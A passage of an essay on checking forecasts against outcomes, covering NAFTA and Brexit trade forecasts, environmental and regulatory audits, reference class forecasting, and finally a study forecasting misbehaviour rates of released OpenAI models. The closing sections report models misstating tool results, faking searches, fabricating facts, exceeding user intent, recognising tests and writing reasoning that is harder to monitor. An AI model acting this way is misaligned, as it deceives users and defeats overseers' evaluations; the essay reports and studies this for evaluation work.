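Here ŵ is welfare after the change divided by welfare before it, and λ̂ is the same ratio for the share of spending that goes to home-produced goods (the home share). The trade elasticity ε measures how much imports respond to trade costs, and is negative. Suppose ε is −5 and an assessor forecasts that the home share will fall from 80 to 78 per cent, which implies a welfare gain of 0.5 per cent. If the home share actually falls to 70 per cent, the gain is 2.7 per cent. An assessor who underestimates the change in trade by a factor of five therefore underestimates the gain by about as much. The formula applies to trade costs that yield no revenue, such as delays at a border. The gain from removing a tariff is smaller,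 because the government also loses the revenue.

The NAFTA record does not fit well with the charge that these models are biased in favour of free trade. Their forecasts of trade were mostly too low, so their forecasts of the gain from trade may have been too low as well. The same error would have made any forecast of disruption too low, since workers have to change jobs when trade patterns shift.

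### Brexit, a trade agreement in reverse

When the United Kingdom voted in June 2016 to leave the European Union, it chose to raise trade barriers with its largest trading partner. The International Monetary Fund had already collected many economists' forecasts of the effects. On average, the economists predicted a long-run loss of about 4 per cent of GDP compared with staying in, and they assumed that most of it would appear within five years.

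Nelson recalls in *The UK is still counting the cost of Brexit* that the government of the day also warned of "an immediate and profound shock". It had assumed that trade ties would break at once, but Britain did not leave until the end of January 2020, and its trading rules with the EU hardly changed until 2021. Nelson concludes that the warnings were wrong only about timing. That is generous to the government, since voters who heard "immediate" had good reason to expect a recession that year.

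*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of the forecasts with the outcome. The revised version estimates that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced GDP by 6 to 8 per cent, investment by 12 to 13 per cent, and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 per cent each. It concludes that the forecasts were relatively accurate in the short to medium term but underestimated the damage over a decade.

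UK output per head grew by about 4 per cent between the referendum and early 2025, but the 6 to 8 per cent loss is an estimate relative to a Britain that stayed in the EU. The Greater London Authority (2026) notes that estimating what would have happened in that case requires a comparison group. Bloom and colleagues built two.

### Comparing countries and comparing firms

Bloom and colleagues first compare Britain with 33 other advanced economies. Before the referendum, output per head in Britain grew about as fast as in the group, and afterwards it fell behind. The size of the gap depends on how much weight each country gets, so they average the results from five sets of weights. One set weights all countries equally, and others give more weight to large economies, to large economies nearby, or to Britain's main trading partners.

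The fifth set of weights comes from a synthetic control, a mix of countries chosen to track Britain closely before the vote. A computer searched for the mix that best matched British output per head from 2006 to early 2016, using data on trade, investment, education and other factors. The mix was 61.4 per cent United States, 10.9 per cent Estonia, 9.5 per cent Greece and 6.7 per cent Italy, with small amounts of four other countries. The gap in early 2025 ranged from 6 to 10 per cent across the five sets of weights and averaged 8 per cent.

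The second method compares British firms with one another. Bloom and colleagues measured how closely each of about 7,000 firms was tied to the EU before the vote, on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged six figures, including the share of its sales that went to the EU and the share of its workforce from other EU countries. They then estimated this equation:

Y_it = β(E_i × Post_t) + f_i + m_t + e_it

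Y is firm i's growth in an outcome such as investment in year t. E is the firm's exposure to the EU, and Post is 0 before the referendum and 1 after it. The term f allows for permanent differences between firms, m for anything that affects all firms in the same year, and e for chance. The coefficient β is a difference-in-differences estimate, which measures how much growth worsened after the vote at more exposed firms relative to less exposed ones.

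Investment at the average firm, which had an exposure of about 0.1, grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have with no exposure. The shortfall adds up to about 12 per cent over the seven years from 2017 to 2023. Bloom and colleagues also found annual losses of about 0.5 percentage points each in employment and in productivity within firms, and combined all three effects into a loss of 6 per cent of GDP.

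Using both methods helps because they have different weaknesses. Comparing countries cannot fully separate the effects of Brexit from those of the pandemic or national policies. It also understates the harm to Britain if Brexit hurt Britain's European neighbours too, as it probably did. Comparing firms largely avoids the first problem, because the firms that the pandemic hit hardest were mostly not the ones with the closest ties to the EU. But it assumes that Brexit did not affect firms without such ties, and some of them surely lost customers when other firms cut back.

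The firm-level evidence is mixed. Bloom and colleagues found no significant effect of exposure on firms' sales growth or on output per worker. They suggest that higher costs pushed up prices, so firms sold less but took in as much money. That is plausible, but it means the 6 per cent figure depends on an argument about prices as well as on the data.

### The dispute over the comparison

Press reports often set the estimate against a lower official figure. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) put the loss at £180 billion to £240 billion, and contrasted it with the 4 per cent given by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster. According to Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), the OBR's figure is an average of long-term forecasts by other institutions and academics. It therefore cannot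 show that the early forecasters were right.

The OBR judged that two-fifths of the loss had occurred before the new trade agreement took effect at the start of 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *GDP loss, decline in productivity and more*. That would be a loss of 1.6 per cent, whereas Bloom and colleagues put the loss in 2021 at 4 to 6 per cent.

Julian Jessop, an economist writing for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argues that the comparison is flawed because US growth has been exceptional since 2020, so a synthetic Britain weighted three-fifths towards the United States will have grown implausibly fast. He adds that output per head in Britain has grown about as fast as in Germany and France, and that a British economy 8 per cent larger would have needed to outgrow both by a wide margin. Bloom responds, in a report carried by Daily Ittefaq (2026), that Britain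 had been growing fast before the vote and could have at least partly kept up with the United States.

Jessop's objection is strong against the synthetic control, which gives one of the two largest estimates. It is weaker against the estimate weighted towards large nearby economies, which still shows a gap of 6 per cent. The comparison between firms does not use the United States. But a country that matched Britain for the ten years before 2016 might not have kept matching it through a pandemic and an energy crisis, and no choice of weights can settle whether it would have.

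Estimates from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), another forecaster, show how much depends on the choice. *Revisiting the Effect of Brexit* (NIESR, 2023) calculated that real income per head would have been 8 to 9 per cent higher if the trends since 2010 had continued, but cautioned that Brexit could not account for the whole gap. NIESR's later estimate of Brexit's own effect was far smaller, as the table shows.

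| Source | Loss | Year | What it implies about the forecast of 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | 4–6% | 2021 | About right, or somewhat low |
| Bloom and colleagues | 6–8% | End of 2025 | Too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2 |
| NIESR | 2–3% | 2023 | Too high, if most of the loss was due within five years |
| NIESR | 5–6% | 2035 | Somewhat low, but this is another forecast |
| OBR | 4% | Long run | Nothing, since it is an average of such forecasts |

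Nelson reports that economists broadly agree on a loss of 4 to 6 per cent. If the loss was that size, the average forecast was out by a factor of 1.5 at most, which is much more accurate than the NAFTA models' trade forecasts. In all these estimates, Brexit made Britain poorer. Forecasters may have been too optimistic about the full decade, but this is less certain than Bloom and colleagues suggest in their abstract, because it depends on the comparison group.

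The estimated loss of investment was also revised. It was 12 to 18 per cent in the November 2025 version of the paper, and the revision lowered the top of that range to 13 per cent. Anyone who had scored an investment forecast against the first version would have needed to score it again.

### Right for partly the wrong reasons

The match in 2021 is only weak support for the forecasts. Most forecasters had expected Brexit to raise trade barriers, reducing trade and then productivity. But the new barriers only began in January 2021, and goods trade with the EU did not fall significantly before then, so most of the loss that Bloom and colleagues find by that year must have had another cause.

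They point to uncertainty. After the referendum, just under 40 per cent of firms named Brexit as one of their three main sources of uncertainty, and the figure reached about 55 per cent in early 2019, while Parliament was repeatedly rejecting withdrawal deals. Firms postponed investment. About a quarter of finance directors spent between one and five hours a week preparing for Brexit, and nearly a tenth spent six hours or more. The average forecast left out the cost of this uncertainty, which few people in 2016 expected to last so long.

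According to the Daily Ittefaq report, about half of the total loss of 6 to 8 per cent came from surprise and uncertainty and the other half from trade barriers. On that split, the barriers caused a loss of 3 to 4 per cent. The forecasters had modelled the barriers and were nearly right about them, but they missed a political process that doubled the damage. Bloom and colleagues conclude in *Brexit's slow‑burn hit to the UK economy* that a forecaster can get the economics right and still be wrong about delays and renegotiation. Trade assessments are open to the same error because they commonly assume that governments will carry out an agreement as written and on time.

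The trade forecast has held up so far, at least for goods. The OBR expected Britain's total trade with all countries to be about 15 per cent lower in the long run than if it had stayed in the EU. The Centre for European Reform's *Ten years on, Brexit's economic impact is becoming clearer* (2026) estimates that Brexit has cut goods exports by 16 per cent and goods imports by 14 per cent. These estimates exclude services, which have done better. Most economists attribute that to the pandemic, which raised demand for services that firms could sell online.

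### Industries, people and dates

This evidence suggests that a forecast of the total effect on a large economy can get the direction right and, with luck, the size to within a factor of two. Forecasts for individual industries are much less dependable, and the total can hide larger losses in some of them. British exports to the EU fell by about 12 per cent overall, but agricultural and food exports fell by nearly 30 per cent.

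Trade models seldom forecast who gains and who loses, so there is hardly any record of how accurate such forecasts are. A typical model gives each country a single representative household, which receives all the wages and profits. It can forecast that this household will be 0.1 per cent better off, but not that a particular town will lose its main employer. Yet studies of actual agreements keep finding large differences within industries. After the 1988 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, productivity rose significantly in the Canadian industries whose tariffs fell most, while the least productive plants cut jobs. Brexit did the most damage to productive firms with international business. Anton Spisak of the Centre for European Reform says the few who benefited included consultants, lawyers and probably customs agents.

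Timing is the weakest part of the record. Most of the models in use are static, meaning they compare an economy before and after a change without dating the "after". Evaluators have to choose the period themselves, and a different choice would have given different scores. Fox and colleagues stopped at 2008, by which time all the NAFTA tariff cuts had taken effect. Kehoe and colleagues started their count two years before the base year for tariffs, because firms often react to an agreement before it begins.

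Forecasters did give dates for the damage from Brexit, but they expected it too soon. An official who checked in 2018 would have found little sign of it and might reasonably have concluded that the warnings were false. Even in 2025, few people could have noticed the loss themselves, because average income had risen.

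## Audits of environmental and regulatory predictions

An audit covers more decisions in less depth than the studies of the NAFTA and Brexit forecasts, which each examined one. Auditors collect predictions from past assessments and compare each with what happened, usually using data that others gathered. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, distinguishes this kind of audit from a compliance audit, which checks whether developers met regulators' conditions. A developer can meet every condition and still cause more harm than the assessors predicted.

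### Culhane's audit of American statements

In the decade after the National Environmental Policy Act became law, 75 US federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements. Paul Culhane drew a random sample of 150 filed between 1974 and 1978, and chose 29 to follow up, preferring projects old enough to have five years of results. The 29 covered water projects, public lands, highways, buildings and energy. He reported his findings in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

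The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and only one gave a numerical probability. Another 11 per cent predicted no impact, and the rest used only words. One statement, for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, said that the school system had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. Enrolment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast was consistent with anything from a further fall in enrolment to a doubling.

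Culhane and his team looked for evidence on 239 of the forecast impacts. They had planned a statistical comparison of trends before and after each project, but the data were too uneven, so they judged each case individually.

| Outcome compared with forecast | Impacts |
|---|---|
| Close to the forecast | 65 |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 |
| Right direction, but smaller than forecast | 25 |
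| Right direction, but larger than forecast | 10 |
| Some impact forecast, none clearly visible | 18 |
| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 |
| Unanticipated or badly understated | 8 |
| Other, including disputed and trivial cases | 34 |

The measured accuracy of forecasts depends on how an auditor treats vague ones. In Culhane's audit, 29 per cent of the impacts were close to their forecasts or arguably so. Counting vague forecasts, obvious ones and a few similar cases as accurate raises the figure to 64 per cent. Culhane cautiously concluded that the forecasts were "not inaccurate".

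Some of the clear failures were confident predictions. An assessment of a housing estate in Virginia said there was "no possibility" that bullets from a nearby firing range would overshoot it. The forecast had no number in it but was precise enough to test, and in April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens on the estate.

When assessors correctly predicted the direction of an impact but not its size, they overestimated it more often than they underestimated it. Overestimating was not always cautious, because many of the impacts were benefits. The US Army Corps of Engineers' economic case for deepening a channel near Boston depended on larger tankers using it. After the channel was deepened, the number of deep-draught ships fell because the power station that had been their main customer closed. Economic forecasts were the least accurate of the four main types in the audit.

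More recent evidence from British Columbia is consistent with this. Three coal mines in the habitat of endangered caribou produced only 59 per cent of the forecast jobs and 34 per cent of the forecast corporate tax revenue. The case for approving the mines rested on weighing such benefits against the damage to the habitat, so overstating the benefits could sway the decision as easily as understating the harm.

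Culhane also found that agencies generally kept their promises to reduce harm. Forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate, and none was rated "close". His team interviewed people who knew the projects and learned of only three unanticipated impacts. This is reassuring about large, visible effects, but interviewees could report only what somebody had noticed. Only one of the three impacts was harmful. Dredging in Tacoma harbour had stirred up toxic material, which was discovered only because later studies found that the sediment was toxic.

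### Buckley's audit and the meaning of 44 per cent

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, excluded vague statements and measured how close each scientifically testable prediction came to the outcome. The predictions' average accuracy was 44 per cent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The 44 per cent figure measures how close predictions came to the actual values, not the share that came true. On the natural reading, accuracy is the smaller of the predicted and actual values divided by the larger, so a prediction that is 44 per cent accurate is wrong by a factor of about 2.3. The trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer misunderstood this when it concluded, in *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000), that a coin flip would have done better. A coin flip cannot predict the concentration of a pollutant to within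 a factor of 2.3. The average does hide some much larger errors, and the magazine reports that a few predictions were off by a factor of more than 100.

Buckley found that predictions were 33 per cent accurate on average where the impact was more severe than predicted, and 53 per cent accurate where it was as severe as predicted or less so. A single prediction that was 33 per cent accurate would be wrong by a factor of 3, and one that was 53 per cent accurate by a factor of 1.9. The standard errors were 9 and 6 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant by his test, though not by a wide margin. This suggests that assessors tended to make larger errors when they underestimated harm.

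### Predictions that nobody can check

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could check 488 of them (56 per cent). They judged 383 of those (almost 80 per cent) accurate or nearly accurate, and 105 inaccurate.

That rate applies only to the predictions the auditors could check. The success rate for the whole set would be 44 per cent if all the other 377 were wrong and 88 per cent if all were right. Neither extreme is likely, but the audit cannot show where the actual rate falls between them.

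Testable predictions are probably untypical, in ways that could raise or lower measured accuracy. Agencies are more likely to have data on things that are easy to measure, such as traffic or school enrolment, and these may also be easier to predict. In an audit of laws meant to protect the environment, Culhane's team obtained usable time series for 42 economic impacts but only 9 sets of numerical data on biological ones. But a precise prediction is easier to prove wrong than a vague one, so an auditor who discards the vague ones, as Buckley did, will tend to report a lower score.

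Lack of money is a common reason for missing data. Ann Joyner, an environmental planner, told Canadian Consulting Engineer that consultants use formulas to predict how far a waste site should be from homes because of noise, dust and traffic, but seldom go back to ask the residents. Clients rarely pay for this follow-up. Monitoring tends to be better where a permit or regulation requires it.

The professional body EIANZ says in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that only a handful of studies have tried to verify predictions, and that assessors still make vague and unverifiable statements. EIANZ believes assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often get its size wrong, which fits Culhane's results. AASHTO, the association of US state transport departments, says in a research proposal titled *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental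 Impacts* that there is little or no information on how accurate federal predictions are. A panel proposed for IAIA's 2027 conference of impact assessors would ask what the profession has learned from outcomes over the past 50 years.

In the title of his contribution to the Environment Canada volume, Peter Duinker calls a forecast "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". This must be right for anyone who wants to improve the next assessment, because a wrong number shows how far to correct. Assessors have less reason to agree, because they can defend a vague forecast whatever happens but may be embarrassed by a precise one.

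### What regulations turned out to cost

Before a US agency issues a major regulation, its economists estimate what compliance will cost. Businesses often say these estimates are too low, while environmental groups often say they are too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared estimates for 28 rules with later studies of the actual costs, counting an estimate as accurate if it was within about 25 per cent of the actual cost. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

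For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, however, economists underestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, about as often as they overestimated it. Many of the errors in total cost came from misjudging how much a rule would change, such as how many tonnes of pollution it would remove.

In an invented example, an agency expects 100 factories to fit a filter costing $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. The filters actually cost $1.1 million each, but only 60 factories fit them, for a total of $66 million. Some of the other factories ignore the rule, and others already had filters before it was issued, which means the agency had the baseline wrong. The agency has overestimated the total cost by half, even though it underestimated the price of a filter. A regulation may cost less than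 forecast because it achieved less, as in this example, where the rule removed much less pollution than promised.

Unforeseen innovation explains some of the overestimates of unit cost. Harrington and colleagues found such overestimates most consistently for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. These rules let firms look for the cheapest way to cut pollution, and firms found ways that the agency's economists had not thought of. An estimate based on the technology available before the rule leaves out these savings.

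The sample contains only rules whose outcomes someone had already studied, so it has the same weakness as the environmental audits. Official reviews have since added more rules. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) covered 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22, underestimated it for 14 and been roughly accurate for 11. It concluded that agencies tend to exaggerate both benefits and costs, but benefits more. Harrington questioned the last point a year later, after finding no clear bias in the ratio across a larger set of rules. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Retrospective Study of the Costs of EPA Regulations* (2014) found some signs that its cost estimates had been too high, but it had only four case studies and patchy data.

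### Correcting a forecast by the record

If forecasts of a certain kind are usually wrong in the same direction, forecasters can adjust the next one to compensate. Bent Flyvbjerg, a scholar of large projects, developed this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. It builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project focus on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out.

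Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, collected data on 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast. Rail projects overran by 45 per cent on average. To correct a new forecast, a planner chooses a reference class of similar past projects, works out how often overruns of each size occurred, and adds enough to the new estimate to reduce the chance of an overrun to an acceptable level.

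Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives the example of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters' base estimate was £255 million, and they had added a contingency of about 25 per cent, making roughly £320 million. In the reference class for rail, half the projects had overrun by more than 40 per cent and a fifth by more than 57 per cent. The corrected budgets were therefore:

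- £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million, for an even chance of an overrun
- £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million, for a one in five chance

Officials can apply the correction without knowing why rail projects overrun, whether through optimism, bad luck or promoters who quote a low price to win approval. That is its great practical advantage, but it also leaves room for gaming, because a promoter who knows that officials will add 57 per cent can quote a lower base figure. The choice of class is also open to argument, since a tram resembles a railway in some ways and a road scheme in others. The method cannot help with a harm that nobody forecast, because there is no figure to multiply.

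England's road authority has kept the kind of record that the method requires. *POPE Meta Insight Paper 2019* (2019) draws on 85 Post Opening Project Evaluations (POPE), covering all the major road schemes that opened between 2002 and 2014. Including every scheme prevents officials from evaluating only the successes, and the results are used to improve forecasts for new roads. National Highways' *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) factsheet* explains that some comparisons still fail, for reasons such as missing traffic data, forecasts that do not make clear which stretch of road they refer to, and too few collisions before the scheme opened to estimate what would have happened without it.

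### The record that AI releases would need

An AI developer could correct its forecasts in the same way if it kept a comparable record. For each release, the record would need a numerical forecast for the released version, fixed before launch, and an outcome measured by the same definition over a stated period. It would also have to include the failures. Developers would do better to pool their records, since no company releases models as often as governments have built roads.

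The number of releases limits how much safety the correction can provide. If past errors and the next one come from the same distribution, the chance that the next will be worse than all n past errors is 1/(n + 1). Suppose a developer has four records, in which the measured rate of some misbehaviour was 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 3 times the forecast. Its new forecast is 2 cases per 100,000 responses. Multiplying by 3, the largest past error, gives 6 per 100,000, and the true rate should exceed that about one time in five. The developer would need 19 records to reduce that chance to one in 20 by this method, and 99 to reduce it to one in 100.

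Forecasting 20 kinds of misbehaviour for one release would add less to the record than 20 independent forecasts, because several may fail together if users start giving the model a new kind of work. The assumption that the next error will resemble past ones is also weaker for AI than for railways, because a new model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had. The record would then lack the errors most worth correcting for.

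Assessors of AI systems mostly rate effects on society in words such as "moderate" or "low" rather than in figures that could later be corrected, so it is hard even to start a record of how accurate their forecasts are.

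## Predicted and observed misbehaviour rates of released models

OpenAI has begun to keep a numerical record of this kind, but only for its models' behaviour. Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation, their method of replaying conversations, on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and published both the successful and the failed forecasts.

### How a simulated deployment works

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Last week a user asked GPT-5.2 for the populations of three towns, and then for the total. The researchers remove anything that identifies the user, delete GPT-5.2's last answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. They do the same for a large random sample of conversations.

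An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The researchers add any important ones, write a grading instruction for each kind, and freeze the instructions. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, applies them to the new answers. If it marks 20 answers in 100,000 for a certain fault, that is the forecast rate for that fault. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

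OpenAI's older test uses "challenging prompts", which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. They show how a model responds to difficult requests, but not how often users make them. A random sample of conversations includes difficult requests about as often as users make them.

The simulation replaces only one answer in each conversation, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted to that answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, third-party software built on the models, and any conversation with an attached file. A fault that appears mainly when a model reads long uploaded contracts would therefore be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome.

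### The timing of the forecasts

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of the three earlier models. Eleven of the 20 categories are kinds of harmful content, such as hate and the encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

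Williams and colleagues simulated the earlier releases in hindsight. GPT-5.4 was the only model for which they made forecasts without knowing the outcome. They registered a first set publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them made their own method look worse.

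The table compares simulation with challenging prompts and with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Each figure is the probability of a result at least this favourable to simulation if neither method were really better. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
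| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either rival method. The corrected forecasts beat the challenging-prompts method, but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. All the GPT-5.4 forecasts discussed below are the April ones.

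### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

Williams and colleagues predicted whether a misbehaviour rate would rise or fall by comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's. Challenging prompts exist for nine of the categories, so the two methods can be compared on 27 changes over three successive releases. The observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 (92 per cent), and challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Over all 27 changes, simulation was right 20 times and challenging prompts 16 times. The Decoder reported the 92 per cent as the method's general success rate at predicting trends, but it covers only the 13 larger changes.

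Three of the six wrong predictions from challenging prompts were about extremism. No model failed on the challenging prompts for that category, so they could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 10 other large changes, and challenging prompts predicted 7. Only 4 of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4, and simulation predicted all four correctly, while challenging prompts predicted two.

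Simulation therefore seems to predict whether misbehaviour will rise or fall better than challenging prompts do, though this is based on a small number of cases. Challenging prompts remain useful for testing how a model handles the worst requests. OpenAI still uses them, and reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely to challenging requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does. That is good evidence about difficult requests, but weaker evidence that users will see less misbehaviour overall.

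### How often the models misbehaved

Across 60 forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

These are good figures, but some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will correlate strongly with the observed rates. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts nearly 90 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm. For that model alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change, and both methods have a median error of about 1.5.

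The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
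| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because lying about tools became three times as common, and a developer who had assumed no change would have missed the increase. Calculator hacking means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. It was forecast to become rare but became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

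Over all 20 categories, simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change. It scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones a developer most needs to know about. However, a developer can identify those categories only after release. Before release, the developer knows only where the simulation forecasts a large change. The simulation forecast a large change from GPT-5.2's observed rates in eight categories, and it did better than the no-change forecast in only four of them.

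Nine of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. One release is too little data to correct the next forecasts based on past errors, as planners do with railway budgets.

### The simulated environment and changes in use

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the simulated environment (the software and tools around the model) differs from the real one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. Because these requests came from real use of the model, any remaining gap between the simulated and observed rates had to come from the environment.

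Suppose a simulation based on old conversations gives 4 cases per 100,000, one based on new conversations gives 6, and the observed rate is 18. The original forecast is too low by a factor of 4.5, with changed use accounting for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 3. If the observed rate were 3 instead, the environment would have caused an error of a factor of 2 in the opposite direction. The two errors would partly cancel, and the original forecast of 4 would look quite accurate.

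For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will do. That is reasonable, but only another release can show whether the fix works. The four models were also similar and came out within about seven months, so the study provides little evidence about how accurate forecasts would be for a model that leads people to do something quite new.

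For the typical category, a single model's misbehaviour rate varied more while it was in use than the rate changed from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on the most recent conversations. This should help with the first weeks, but a forecast that is accurate in the second week could still be wrong in the third month.

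### Coding agents

The environment is hardest to simulate for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. One coding task can involve hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could also cause the damage the researchers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. They then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the third model would choose the simulated continuation 50 per cent of the time. It did so 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent when it had all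 of them.

The conversations came from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI used them to forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that it went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low rate. OpenAI then simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. These forecasts can be checked, but Williams and colleagues give no observed rates for GPT-5.5, so their results don't show whether realistic tools make the forecast rates accurate.

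### Models that recognise a test

A forecast will be too low if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. For every kind of conventional test, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of the records as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones as tests.

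A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily act on that, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of possible grading or oversight. They found them in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, but in 62 to 76 per cent of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating. The rate in simulated conversations was again close to the rate in real ones, which is probably the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests.

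The advantage may shrink as models improve, because a better model might spot simulations that GPT-5.2 did not. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one participant observes that tool errors and unexpected changes to files can make a model mention that it may be in a test. These mishaps have the same effect in real use, so a simulation without them could make the model less suspicious than it would be after release.

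Conventional tests already have this problem with newer models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and found that it recognised tests more often than earlier models did. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low misbehaviour rates in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

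Transformer also reports that Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In deployment simulation, the grader reads the model's reasoning to decide, for example, whether the model knew that a claim was false. If a model stops writing that knowledge down, the forecast and the observed rate will both fall, even if the model deceives users as often as before.

### A version with public conversations

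Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older models if they agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

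The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with observed rates, and 95 per cent of them were within a factor of about 11. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared at a rate similar to the real one, although nobody was using GPT-5.1 when WildChat was collected.

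The public version did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, where its errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories on a raw measure. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting, so they provide little evidence of how a model behaves several hours into a programming job.

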